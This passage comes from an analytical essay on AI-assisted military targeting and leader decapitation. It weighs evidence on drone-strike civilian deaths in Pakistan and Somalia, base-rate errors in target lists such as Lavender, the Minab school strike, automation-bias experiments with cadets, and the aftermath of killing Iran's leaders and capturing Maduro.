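| All deaths | 2,256 | 1,014 |
| Civilian share of deaths | 27% | 9% |

Raman and colleagues estimate that the rule prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or about two per strike. They found no sudden drop in the number of strikes or militants killed in July 2011, which suggests that the United States kept killing militants at about the same rate but killed fewer bystanders. They calculate that the rule saved about 320 civilians in total, assuming that later strikes would otherwise have been as deadly to civilians as Obama's earlier ones.

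The fall in deaths is too large to doubt, but its date and cause are less certain. Raman and colleagues chose July 2011 partly by searching the casualty data for the sharpest break. Researchers who first pick the month where the drop looks largest will tend to find a drop when they test for one. The interviews support the date, but also indicate that the new guidance took about a year to spread.

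The estimate of 12 deaths a month narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance in its most cautious version. It falls to about 8.5 and becomes less certain when the analysis includes four years on either side of the date. Analyzing individual strikes instead of monthly figures also showed no sudden drop.

Other things changed too. Ansari credits better drones, more analysts and linguists, and better systems for combining intelligence, and reports that civilian deaths had fallen every year since 2009. After the Datta Khel strike, an internal review gave the State Department more say over strikes and Pakistani leaders advance notice of some of them. Those two changes were also rules, so they support the idea that rules matter, even if "near certainty" was only one of several. The campaign had also killed many of its most important targets by then, which may have made officials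 less willing to accept civilian deaths.

Raman and colleagues go too far when they conclude that strikes came to kill only their intended targets. They counted everyone not reported as a civilian as an intended target, which would include an unidentified man whom newspapers called a militant. Their 95 percent precision figure is also an average of monthly percentages. Of all the people killed after July 2011, 9 percent were civilians.

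*Analyzing the Impacts of Targeted Killing*, a broader review of the campaigns, found a similar improvement. It reports that civilians may have made up more than 20 percent of those killed from 2002 to 2012, but only about 4 percent from 2013 to 2021. According to the review, the United States still struggled to meet its own standard because it never made preventing civilian harm a routine part of its operations.

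### Did restraint let militants attack more?

*Double Standards* does not test whether militant violence rose after the rule took effect. Later articles by its authors argue that the rule did the United States little harm. *A More Just Drone War Is Within Reach* points to the absence of major terrorist attacks on American soil during Obama's presidency. This is surprising because a gunman who had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. Modern War Institute's *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes* makes the narrower claim that the rule did not expose the country to attacks from Pakistan.

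Even the narrower claim is weak evidence, because successful attacks on the United States planned in Pakistan were so rare that a few years without one would have been likely under either rule. Militants who escaped posed the greatest risk to Pakistanis and Afghans, so a proper test would count attacks on them.

Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes* reports that one policy analyst told the researchers the rule had led to "missed opportunities" to kill terrorists, but that this is difficult to confirm. The researchers found no sudden drop in strikes or militant deaths when the rule began, so any missed opportunities were probably few at first. The rule seems to have saved many civilians, but its effect on militant violence is unknown.

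### How a small error rate produces a bad list

AI changes the problem because it can search a whole population instead of following up a tip. Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 10,000 belong to an armed group. A system correctly flags 90 percent of the members and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It lists 9,000 members and 9,900 non-members, so more than half the people on the list are not members.

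The system still classifies almost 99 percent of the population correctly. It produces a bad list because non-members outnumber members by 99 to one, so a small percentage of them is a large number of people. If p is the share of members in the population, s the share of members the system finds and f the share of non-members it wrongly flags, then the share of the list that is correct is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

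In the example, this is 47.6 percent. For 90 percent of the list to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one non-member in 1,000.

The same system does much better if it starts with a tip. If informants have named 1,000 people and half of them are members, the system flags 450 members and five others, so 99 percent of its list is correct. Scarcity gave analysts this advantage without anyone planning it, because they couldn't examine everyone and so examined people they already had reason to suspect.

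Commanders can also make the list worse by asking for more names. If they lower the score that counts as suspicious, the system might find 95 percent of members but wrongly flag 3 percent of everyone else. The list would gain 500 members and 19,800 non-members, leaving only about a quarter of the people on it as actual members.

### What is known about Lavender

Israel's Lavender system is the closest real case. According to Ynet, intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that the military had checked a random sample of the system's results, found it 90 percent accurate, and then approved its widespread use. If that means 90 percent of the people it marked were militants, Lavender's list was much more accurate than the one in the example, but it would still contain about 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 names.

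The figure also depends on what the military counted as a militant. Fortune reported that the data used to develop Lavender included some civil defence workers. The system also sometimes marked people only loosely connected to an armed group. If the officers who checked the sample relied on the same phone records as the software, they could have repeated its mistakes.

An officer quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that speed, one person could get through 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days. At four hours a name, the work would take 74 people a full year. Checking a target's sex also leaves many errors. In the earlier example, if half the wrongly flagged people were women and all the members were men, 35 percent of the names left after the check would still be wrong.

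The reported limits on civilian deaths may have mattered more than the error rate. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) cites officers who said that in the first weeks of the war the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. In ten strikes on junior targets, a 10 percent error rate means one wrong target, while an allowance of 15 permits up to 150 civilian deaths, so perfect identification would prevent only a small part of that toll.

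Israel disputes much of this account. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Israeli military maintains Lavender is only a database, denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and says analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) quotes the military as saying that it weighs the expected civilian harm for each target individually.

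Abraham's sources were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite later Washington Post reporting and conclude that the story of decisions made in seconds was probably wrong. They think the system's results reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders chose to require. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the evidence points to more interest in speed than in accuracy, but that nobody can settle the facts without access to the systems.

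If Kahn and colleagues are right, longer reviews would not have solved the problem, because the reviewers would have been applying a lenient standard correctly. The commanders who set that standard would then bear more responsibility than the officers who approved each name.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia offers a rough comparison of strikes with and without AI. Project Maven's computer vision reached an American base there in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. About one strike in seven reportedly killed or injured civilians before Maven, and more than one in five did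 afterwards.

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of about 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from the rise in that average to about 0.52.

Looser rules are at least as good an explanation as AI. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted the Obama-era restrictions there. Those restrictions therefore applied for most of the two years before Maven arrived and none of the two years after.

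The best way to separate the two causes would be to examine the months between March and December 2017, when the rules were already loose but Maven had not arrived. The two-year totals don't separate those months, but other records suggest that the change had begun. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* timeline lists 35 air and drone strikes in 2017. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) investigated five incidents with civilian casualties, including two in October and November 2017 and a third on 6 December, around the time Maven arrived. American strikes were probably killing civilians under the new rules before the software could have contributed, though five cases can't establish a trend.

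The first version of Maven may also have been too crude to have much effect. The journalist Katrina Manson reports that its early models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. They may have done better in Somalia, because the developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. He concludes, more cautiously, that there is no evidence that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer. This fair conclusion counts against the promise that better software will protect civilians without better rules. But the figures don't show that Maven caused the rise in deaths, and they can't show how the far more capable systems of 2026 affect civilians.

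### Will reviewers overrule the software?

Armies often answer these worries by promising that a person must approve every strike. That helps only if the person is willing and able to reject the machine's recommendation. One possible obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies.

Kahn and colleagues tested for it in 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadet then usually received advice, which was randomly right or wrong and labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all 25 or younger and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

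On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These figures seem low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably exaggerates people's distrust of AI, because anyone who kept the same answer was counted as having rejected the advice. That appears to include people who had already answered correctly.

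Ignoring a machine's output can be as deadly as following it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board.

The results suggest that training helps, though cadets may differ from the public in other ways. The task was also much easier to check than a target list. A cadet who doubted the AI could look at the wings again, but an officer can't tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to Hamas. And the cadets judged ten aircraft, not several hundred names at the end of a long shift.

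Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Trusting a well-tested adviser is sensible, but in a real command post the assurance may come from a company that sells the system or a commander who wants more targets. Well-trained officers may be the most inclined to act on it.

### The school at Minab

The experiment tested only whether people act on bad advice, so it could not test whether they fail to act because the software gives no warning. American investigators reportedly found that kind of mistake after the strike at Minab.

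On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in a southern Iranian town. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. A Bloomberg investigation, which drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, reported that at least 123 of the dead were children. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI (summarised in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). The headline overstates the finding, since AI was only one of the causes they named.

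凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports, gives the fullest account of the error. American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images showed that its use had changed, with brightly painted walls and a football pitch visible by 2018. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

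Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, each side assumed checking was the other's job.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but we still wouldn't know what the person checked. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then, so AI's exact role in the strike remains unresolved.

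Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because the evidence that the site had changed was eight years old. Better software might have prevented the strike, since Maven is supposed to connect forgotten notes to target files. But on a day when American forces hit about 1,000 targets, an old mistake in one file could easily go unnoticed unless someone was specifically assigned to look for it.

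### Which rules could replace scarcity?

An evidence standard has the best record. The Pakistani figures suggest that requiring more certainty can save many civilians without immediately reducing the number of strikes. For an AI-generated list, the standard should apply to the probability that each person on it is a legitimate target, because a system that classifies 99 percent of a population correctly can still produce a list that is mostly wrong. The standard should also limit harm to bystanders, because the bystander deaths reportedly allowed in Gaza could have far outnumbered deaths from mistaken identity.

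But officials can claim to be nearly certain after 20 seconds, so the people applying a standard also need enough time to do it. Raman and colleagues recommend red-teaming, in which outside analysts challenge the case for a strike, and argue that few strikes are too urgent for it. Requiring a minimum time for each review would also limit the number of targets. If each target needs four hours of independent checking, 20 reviewers working eight-hour days can check 40 targets a day.

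A rich military could afford much more checking. At that rate, the 340 or so targets a day that the United States struck in Iran would have needed 170 reviewers, compared with the more than 100,000 people who use Maven Smart System. Good reviewers are harder to find than software users, but cost is not a convincing reason to skip the checks. The cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff before Minab suggest that governments will skip them when they don't consider them important.

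A cap on the number of targets would restore the need to rank them. But it would not make the list more accurate, and a government facing an invasion would probably abandon it. The United States already caps civilian deaths per strike, and officials raise or lower those caps for political reasons. Such a cap can come to be treated as permission, because an officer who may kill up to 15 bystanders has less reason to look for a way to kill none.

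Public reporting works more slowly, by making past strikes more politically damaging, and it depends on people outside the military counting the casualties. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, even though its internal documents tracked allegations that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. In a 2026 report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen the previous year had killed more than 140 civilians. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) notes that the admission followed Airwars' own strike-by-strike record of the bombing.

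Reporting can also lead to stricter rules. Obama said criticism from Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International encouraged him to tighten oversight of drones, even though he thought some of it was unfair. It would be even more useful if governments disclosed which strikes relied on AI, because outsiders could then compare their error rates with those of other strikes.

The most promising replacement for scarce intelligence is therefore a strict evidence standard, enforced by reviewers who have a guaranteed minimum time for each target and do not answer to the commander who wants the strike. Outside monitors can help reveal when the standard fails. But scarce intelligence also restrained governments that did not want to be restrained, which these rules can't do. A state that uses AI to hunt its opponents at home may control the data, the reviewers and the press.

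## What happens when the leader of a state is killed?

Killing a state's leader can change the country's politics, but it rarely gives a foreign attacker the government it wants. The best statistical study found that autocracies became democracies more often after an assassin succeeded than after one failed. But nearly all of those attacks took place in the leader's own country, and most were carried out by a lone attacker. When Israel and the United States killed Iran's supreme leader and many other officials in 2026, a more hardline government took over and was still in power in December.

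### Assassinations since 1875

Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, searched three American newspapers for attempts on the lives of national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Like Johnston and Rigterink after them, they compared successful attempts with failed ones because luck often decides which succeed. In 1939, for example, bad weather grounded Hitler's flight, so he left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train, 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there.

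They found 298 attempts and focused on the 251 in which the attacker used the weapon. Fifty-nine leaders died, or about one in four. The countries where the leader died were similar to those where he survived in wealth, democracy and involvement in war, and differed noticeably only in population.

Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies by the following year if an assassin killed the leader than if the attempt failed. The gap was 19 points after ten years and had mostly faded after twenty. Later changes of leader were also more likely to follow legal procedures. Killing a democratic leader had neither effect, presumably because courts, parliaments and elections limit what any one leader can change.

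The results for war are less certain. Wars with more than 1,000 battle deaths were 25 percentage points less likely to continue after the leader was killed, but this difference could be due to chance, and it disappears in the data after 1946, which contain few such wars. Smaller conflicts, with 25 to 999 battle deaths a year, were 33 percentage points more likely to intensify after a successful attempt, though this estimate also comes from few cases. Killing the leader made no difference to whether new wars started.

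Jones and Olken also compared both outcomes with similar years in which nobody attacked the leader. Killing an autocrat raised the chance of a democratic transition by about 13 points, while a failed attempt lowered it by about one, which is indistinguishable from zero. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected change in percentage points is

13p − (1 − p) = 14p − 1.

An attempt adds only 2.5 points on average at the historical success rate of 25 percent, but would add 11.6 at a success rate of 90 percent. If AI made attacks on leaders that reliable, assassinating autocrats would look like a fairly good way to spread democracy, provided killings by foreign governments had the same effects as those in the sample.

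### Why a foreign strike is different

The study's findings probably don't apply to air strikes by a foreign state. None of the leaders it lists as killed died in one. Lone attackers made 59 percent of the attempts, and only 4 percent of attempts took place outside the leader's own country. The study also left out coups, in which the killers wanted power for themselves.

Who killed the leader may affect what the survivors do next. If a citizen shot a dictator, his successors may offer reforms to calm their opponents at home, but if a foreign air force killed him, anyone who proposes reform risks looking like they are helping the enemy, and the country's soldiers have more influence over who rules next.

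A foreign government that kills a leader also tends to do so as part of a war. Jones and Olken found more conflict after both successful and failed attempts in countries that had been at peace, and they suspect that some attempts were the start of a war that was coming anyway. One of their examples is the American attempt to bomb Saddam Hussein just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The strike on Khamenei also opened a war, so the effects of his death are difficult to separate from those of the bombing that followed.

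Finally, attackers usually care more about other goals than about democracy. Israel and the United States wanted Iran to lose its missiles and its nuclear programme, and a democratic Iran might want to keep both.

### Pape's case against bombing leaders

In his 1996 book *Bombing to Win*, the political scientist Robert Pape argued that bombing a state's leaders usually can't force its government to change its behaviour. He gave three reasons: individual leaders are hard to kill, governments are harder to overthrow, and the attacker can rarely be sure that the next government will be more willing to give in. AI mostly helps attackers with the first of these problems.

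In a newspaper column on the Iran war, Pape (2026) argued that killing leaders in nationalist conflicts "often works tactically — and fails strategically". His main example was Dzhokhar Dudayev, the Chechen leader whom Russia had repeatedly failed to find. In April 1996, after the king of Morocco agreed to help arrange peace talks, Russian forces located Dudayev and killed him with missiles. That August, Chechen fighters retook their capital, Grozny, and Russia agreed to withdraw.

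Pape makes the broader claim in CBS News' *Airstrikes alone unlikely to result in regime change in Iran, expert warns* that states have been trying to topple governments with air power alone for more than a century and "it has never worked". The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, published a similar argument. It sees some logic in the idea that killing leaders could weaken a government enough for its people to revolt, but finds almost no historical support for it. People who hate their government may still rally behind it when foreigners bomb them.

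One objection is that most of the attempts in the historical record missed. The United States tried several times to kill Saddam Hussein from the air, and Robert Farley of the University of Kentucky's Patterson School includes those failures in the case against air power. But they show only that Hussein was hard to hit, not how Iraq would have behaved if he had died. A century of failure is therefore weaker evidence against an attacker who can reliably find its targets.

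Killing leaders may also help win a war without changing anyone's mind. A general who dies in the first hour cannot organise a counterattack, and even brief confusion is useful if the attacker can send in troops or destroy missile launchers before they fire. Hezbollah's ten days of silence in 2024 suggest this disruption can be severe. But it is harder to exploit from the air. The successes that defenders of regime change usually cite, such as Germany and Japan in 1945 and Panama in 1989, all involved foreign ground troops.

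A more limited defence is that further strikes may restrict Iran's options and give the attacker something to bargain with. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), this advantage will shrink unless the attacker has a credible plan for turning military damage into a political result.

The attacker also may not need a friendlier successor. Jon Alterman points out in CSIS's *Why Decapitation Will Not Solve the United States’ Iran Problem* that many Israelis would prefer even a chaotic Iran to the one they faced before the war. The United States has much more to lose from chaos there because it has bases, investments and allies around the Persian Gulf. The same strike could therefore be a success for Israel but a failure for the United States.

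### Iran loses two sets of commanders

Israel had already killed many of Iran's top commanders once, on 13 June 2025, the first day of the twelve-day war. The dead included Hossein Salami, who led the Revolutionary Guards, Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of staff of the armed forces, and Hajizadeh, the missile commander. Iran quickly named replacements and fired ballistic missiles at Israel that night.

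Israel and the United States planned their 2026 attack around a meeting of Khamenei and his closest advisers. They expected it on the evening of 28 February but brought the attack forward when Israel learned at the last minute that the meeting would take place that morning, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Besides Khamenei and the defence minister, the strikes killed the head of Iran's defence council, the new commander of the Guards, the new chief of the armed forces and at least a dozen other senior figures. Israel had now killed the holders of the two main military posts twice in less than nine months.

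Khamenei's son Mojtaba was in the same compound. He survived with serious injuries, partly because he had gone out into the garden, but his wife died.

The killings continued for weeks. In late March Israel announced the death of the Guards' naval commander, and its count of senior officials killed since the opening attack passed 250. President Trump said the United States and Israel had killed Iran's leaders and then the people who met to choose new ones. He was exaggerating, because the clerics who chose the new supreme leader had met online and survived the bombing of their building in Qom.

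They chose Mojtaba as the successor, but Vatanka (2026), in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime*, thinks the succession mattered less than the growing power of the Revolutionary Guards, which were built to operate in war. By mid-March, American intelligence agencies expected the government to survive in a weaker but more hardline form, with the Guards in greater control. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the government was battered but stable, and that it felt triumphant after surviving a month of bombing. More militant subordinates had often replaced those killed, and the street protests that might have toppled the government had not happened.

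The war probably strengthened the Guards by making the country more dependent on them and by putting a wounded man who needed protection in place of a ruler with decades of experience managing rival factions. But the Guards were already very powerful in 2025, and Alterman notes that Khamenei was 86 and ailing, and that people were already discussing who would succeed him. Iran might have moved in the same direction if he had died naturally, though Alterman thinks the strike ended a chance to steer it in a different one.

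### A leader nobody sees

Before the 2026 war, Iran tried to protect its leaders mainly by restricting the phones of the men around them. The leaders still met in person, above ground, in central Tehran. After Khamenei's death, the leaders took far stricter precautions. *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026) reports that Mojtaba has not appeared in public since the strike and makes no audio or video broadcasts. He communicates in writing or through deputies.

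These precautions may have helped keep him alive, although the ceasefire in April must have helped too. Meeting online removes the risk that one bomb will kill everyone, but it gives hackers another chance to listen, and Israel has shown it can break into Iran's networks. Written messages are safer but slow.

Hiding also makes it hard to know who is in charge. In March an Israeli security official said Mojtaba made decisions "from time to time". Former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures quoted in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) thought the Guards might now dominate the most important decisions. Azizi argues instead that Mojtaba has been consolidating power.

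Mojtaba's appointments in August fit both accounts. He replaced Mohammad Baqer Zolqadr with Mohsen Rezaei as head of the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates security and foreign policy, and made Zolqadr his political adviser (Reuters' *Who is Iran's Mohsen Rezaei, the hardliner appointed to key security role?* (2026)). Rezaei is a close ally of Mojtaba, but he also commanded the Guards during the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s. Al-Monitor's *'More confrontational'* (2026) describes the new team as preparing for a long confrontation with the United States.

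Mojtaba also appointed six military commanders within 48 hours. In *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, Sharifi interprets this as an effort to fill gaps left by the killings. The appointments came more than five months after the first strikes, which makes them some of the best evidence that the killings caused lasting disruption. However, deputies may have done the work in the meantime, and Iran had kept fighting without the new appointees.

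A leader in hiding is also harder for his enemies to negotiate with. If the United States reaches an agreement with Rezaei, it has to trust that he speaks for Mojtaba and that the Guards will obey them both. An attacker that wants a settlement therefore has a reason to let some leaders live openly.

### The war aims, one at a time

The heavy fighting stopped in April and the two sides signed a memorandum in June, but they later traded strikes over alleged violations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War at Six Months*. In December the United States was still blockading Iranian ports and Iran was still keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed, through which much of the world's oil passes.

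American aims shifted before and during the war (Rajan, *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime*, 2026). On 2 March Trump listed four: destroying Iran's missile capabilities, destroying its navy, preventing it from ever getting a nuclear weapon, and ending its support for armed groups abroad (The Intercept, 2026). He had also suggested that he wanted a new government. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's list a few days later included neither regime change nor the armed groups, according to the Stimson Center.

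Iran had 2,500 to 6,000 ballistic missiles before the war. After about a month, American sources said that the attacks had destroyed a third of Iran's missile and drone arsenal and had probably destroyed, damaged or buried another third (Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). These losses were at least partly temporary. By October, Western officials were telling Bloomberg that Iran had rebuilt missile and drone factories and was well stocked (Ben Ari (2026), in *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*), though the White House disputed this.

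The attack on the navy was presumably also meant to protect shipping, but it has not done so. Even with the Guards' naval commander dead, Iran can threaten tankers from the shore, and the same officials said it still had plenty of anti-ship missiles. Reopening the strait became an American aim only because of the war. Oil cost about $96 a barrel in mid-November, up from $72 just before the war.

Ben-Yishai (2026) estimates in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* that the attackers set Iran's nuclear programme back by three to five years. But Iran may still have enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). In November it was refusing to let UN inspectors into the underground site at Isfahan where much of the uranium is thought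 to be, according to CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site*. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Iran now has more reason than ever to build a bomb, so the attack may also have increased its desire for one.

Iran has not abandoned its allies either. Hezbollah joined the war in March, and by November the Iran-backed Houthis were again fighting Yemen's Saudi-backed government. Rezaei's terms for reopening the strait include an end to the fighting on every regional front, so Iran is still bargaining on behalf of these groups. They are weaker than in 2023, but much of that weakness comes from Israel's earlier wars and the fall of the Syrian government.

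By any ordinary definition, the attempt at regime change in Iran has failed. The leaders are different, but the Islamic Republic still exists, the old leader's son runs it, and its new security chief is a hardliner who led the Guards forty years ago. Trump nevertheless says regime change has happened. In March he argued that Iran's leaders were "all very different than the ones we started off with", and after the April ceasefire he announced "a very productive Regime Change", as the Australian broadcaster SBS reported.

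Killing Iran's leaders probably contributed little to the damage to its missiles and nuclear sites, most of which came from bombing factories, launchers and tunnels. The killings may have slowed Iran's response in the first days and so protected the attacking aircraft, but there is no public measure of how much. Their clearest political effect was on who governs Iran, and they seem to have helped the people the attackers least wanted in power.

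### Venezuela loses its president

The United States removed another head of state that year without killing him. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. According to Perfil's *El gobierno de Trump pidió que la Justicia de EE.UU. otorgue inmunidad* (2026), Washington has recognised her as head of state since March and in July requested immunity for her in a civil lawsuit in Florida.

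Rodríguez made more than 50 government appointments in her first six months. Fermín (2026), in *A seis meses de la extracción*, describes a shift from a defiant government under Maduro to a supervised one under Rodríguez. Maduro's movement still held the presidency, but it now cooperated with the country that had seized him.

Venezuela had not become a democracy, and in September it had no election in sight (Rey Maté, 2026, *Sin elecciones a la vista*). Trump said that the country was not ready for one and that he got along very well with its new government (Prado, 2026, *Trump sobre elecciones en Venezuela*). Rodríguez later told The New Yorker that she had never wanted to run in elections (Runrun.es, 2026, *«Nunca he deseado participar en elecciones» y otras revelaciones de Delcy Rodríguez*).

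The operation succeeded if its aim was a government that would work with Washington. It counts against the strongest version of Pape's argument, because Maduro's successor, Rodríguez, gave in. But it was a ground raid rather than a bombing campaign, and the United States made cooperation unusually attractive. Rodríguez could keep her office and most of her colleagues, and Trump had warned that she might fare worse than Maduro if she refused. By contrast, the United States was asking Iran's leaders to give up their missiles, uranium and allies, which many of them consider necessary for survival.

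Any of three differences could explain why Rodríguez cooperated and Mojtaba Khamenei did not. Venezuela's leader was captured rather than killed, and a leader's colleagues may find it easier to deal with a country that holds him than with one that killed him and his family. Venezuela also lost only one leader, while Iran lost a whole tier, and only Iran went through weeks of bombing. These two cases alone therefore don't show that capturing a leader works better than killing him.

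### What states share with armed groups

Jordan argued that groups with a bureaucracy, popular support and an established ideology survive the loss of a leader. Most states have stronger institutions than any armed group, and both Iran and Venezuela had succession rules. Iran's assembly of clerics chose a new supreme leader during a war, and Venezuela's vice-president was ready to take over. The Revolutionary Guards also gave Iran the kind of organisation that helped Hezbollah and the Islamic State recover from similar losses.

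Alterman gives a similar explanation for why governments survive. A ruler depends on a network of officials, officers and businessmen who would lose their money and protection if the system collapsed, so they have strong reasons to hold it together when he dies. In his view, a decapitated government usually either stays in power in some form or gives way to chaos. He quotes Alexander Downes, a political scientist who surveyed two centuries of regime change, as finding that more than 40 percent of states had a civil war within ten years of a foreign power changing their government. Some of those countries were already unstable, which may be why the foreign power intervened, so the interventions did not necessarily cause all of those wars.

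The comparison with armed groups is less helpful for predicting whether a state's new leader will be more extreme. Rigterink found that armed groups carried out more attacks after a leader's death, probably in part because the new leader could not control his men. Iran's harder line looks more like a deliberate choice by its new leaders. Venezuela's new leader took a softer line, although she came from her predecessor's inner circle.

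Two cases can't establish a rule, especially when they differ in so many ways. To measure the effect of Khamenei's death, we would also need to know what would have happened if Iran had gone through the same bombing and he had survived, which we can't observe. It is also too early to test Jones and Olken's finding on democracy. They estimated that assassinating an autocrat who had ruled for a long time, as Khamenei had, made a democratic transition 20 percentage points more likely within about a year. Even if that estimate applied to foreign air strikes, most countries would still be autocracies after nine months.

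## Does cheap leader targeting make escalation more likely?

Cheap leader targeting probably makes conflicts between states more likely to intensify or spread to new places, mainly because of how the threatened state prepares for and responds to a strike. Any estimate is uncertain because the evidence consists of experiments with drones, a handful of killings and North Korea's published nuclear plans. Some of it suggests the opposite, because governments respond mildly to losing unmanned aircraft, and an attacker who can find a leader again later has less reason to kill him immediately.

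### A lower bar for starting a fight

AI makes a strike cheaper but doesn't reduce the losses from a war that may follow. Suppose the attacker would gain 100 from a leader's death and lose 1,000 from a war. Even a free strike is then worth ordering only if the chance of war is below 10 percent. As strikes become cheaper, a killing can look like an easy alternative to war, and a government that underestimates the chance of war will be more tempted to order one.

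Governments may also give less thought to killing leaders as it becomes routine. During the 2026 war, Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, announced that the military could kill any senior Iranian official without further political approval. Usher (2026) argues in *Killing Khamenei* that having to approve each case had itself been a restraint. Usher, who spent 32 years at the CIA, thinks a future American president could now give a military commander similar power.

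The main objection is that cheap, remote weapons can also keep a crisis small. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone in its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the absence of a crew explains this kind of difference.

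He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a similar aircraft with a crew of four, all of whom had died.

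All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. Seven teams is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If three teams were going to recommend strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment would have given those same three the loss of a crewed aircraft only one time in 35.

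Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Neither test involved elected politicians, who may care more about public anger, or a live opponent who could hit back. But two real events fit the results. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump pointed out that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. Six months later, after a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, he ordered the killing of Qasem Soleimani.

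### Why losing a drone differs from losing a leader

The players in these games had lost a machine, while a government responding to a leadership strike has lost a person, perhaps the most important one in the country.

Lin-Greenberg found that the drone teams held back because they felt little anger and saw little need to damage Katunia's forces. Killing a leader removes both reasons for restraint, because the leader's colleagues are likely to be furious and urgently need to stop the attacker from killing them next. The closest comparison in the games is therefore the loss of the crewed aircraft, though killing four airmen probably provokes less than killing a head of state.

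Drones could still limit escalation in one way, because if a state shoots down the drone watching its leader, the drone's owner can choose not to retaliate. But Lin-Greenberg reports that players in another of his wargames were more willing to shoot down drones, presumably because they expected little retaliation. His later book describes drone incidents as "new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to Seed Daily. More surveillance of leaders could therefore lead to many small clashes, most of which would not escalate further.

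### Striking before the leader moves

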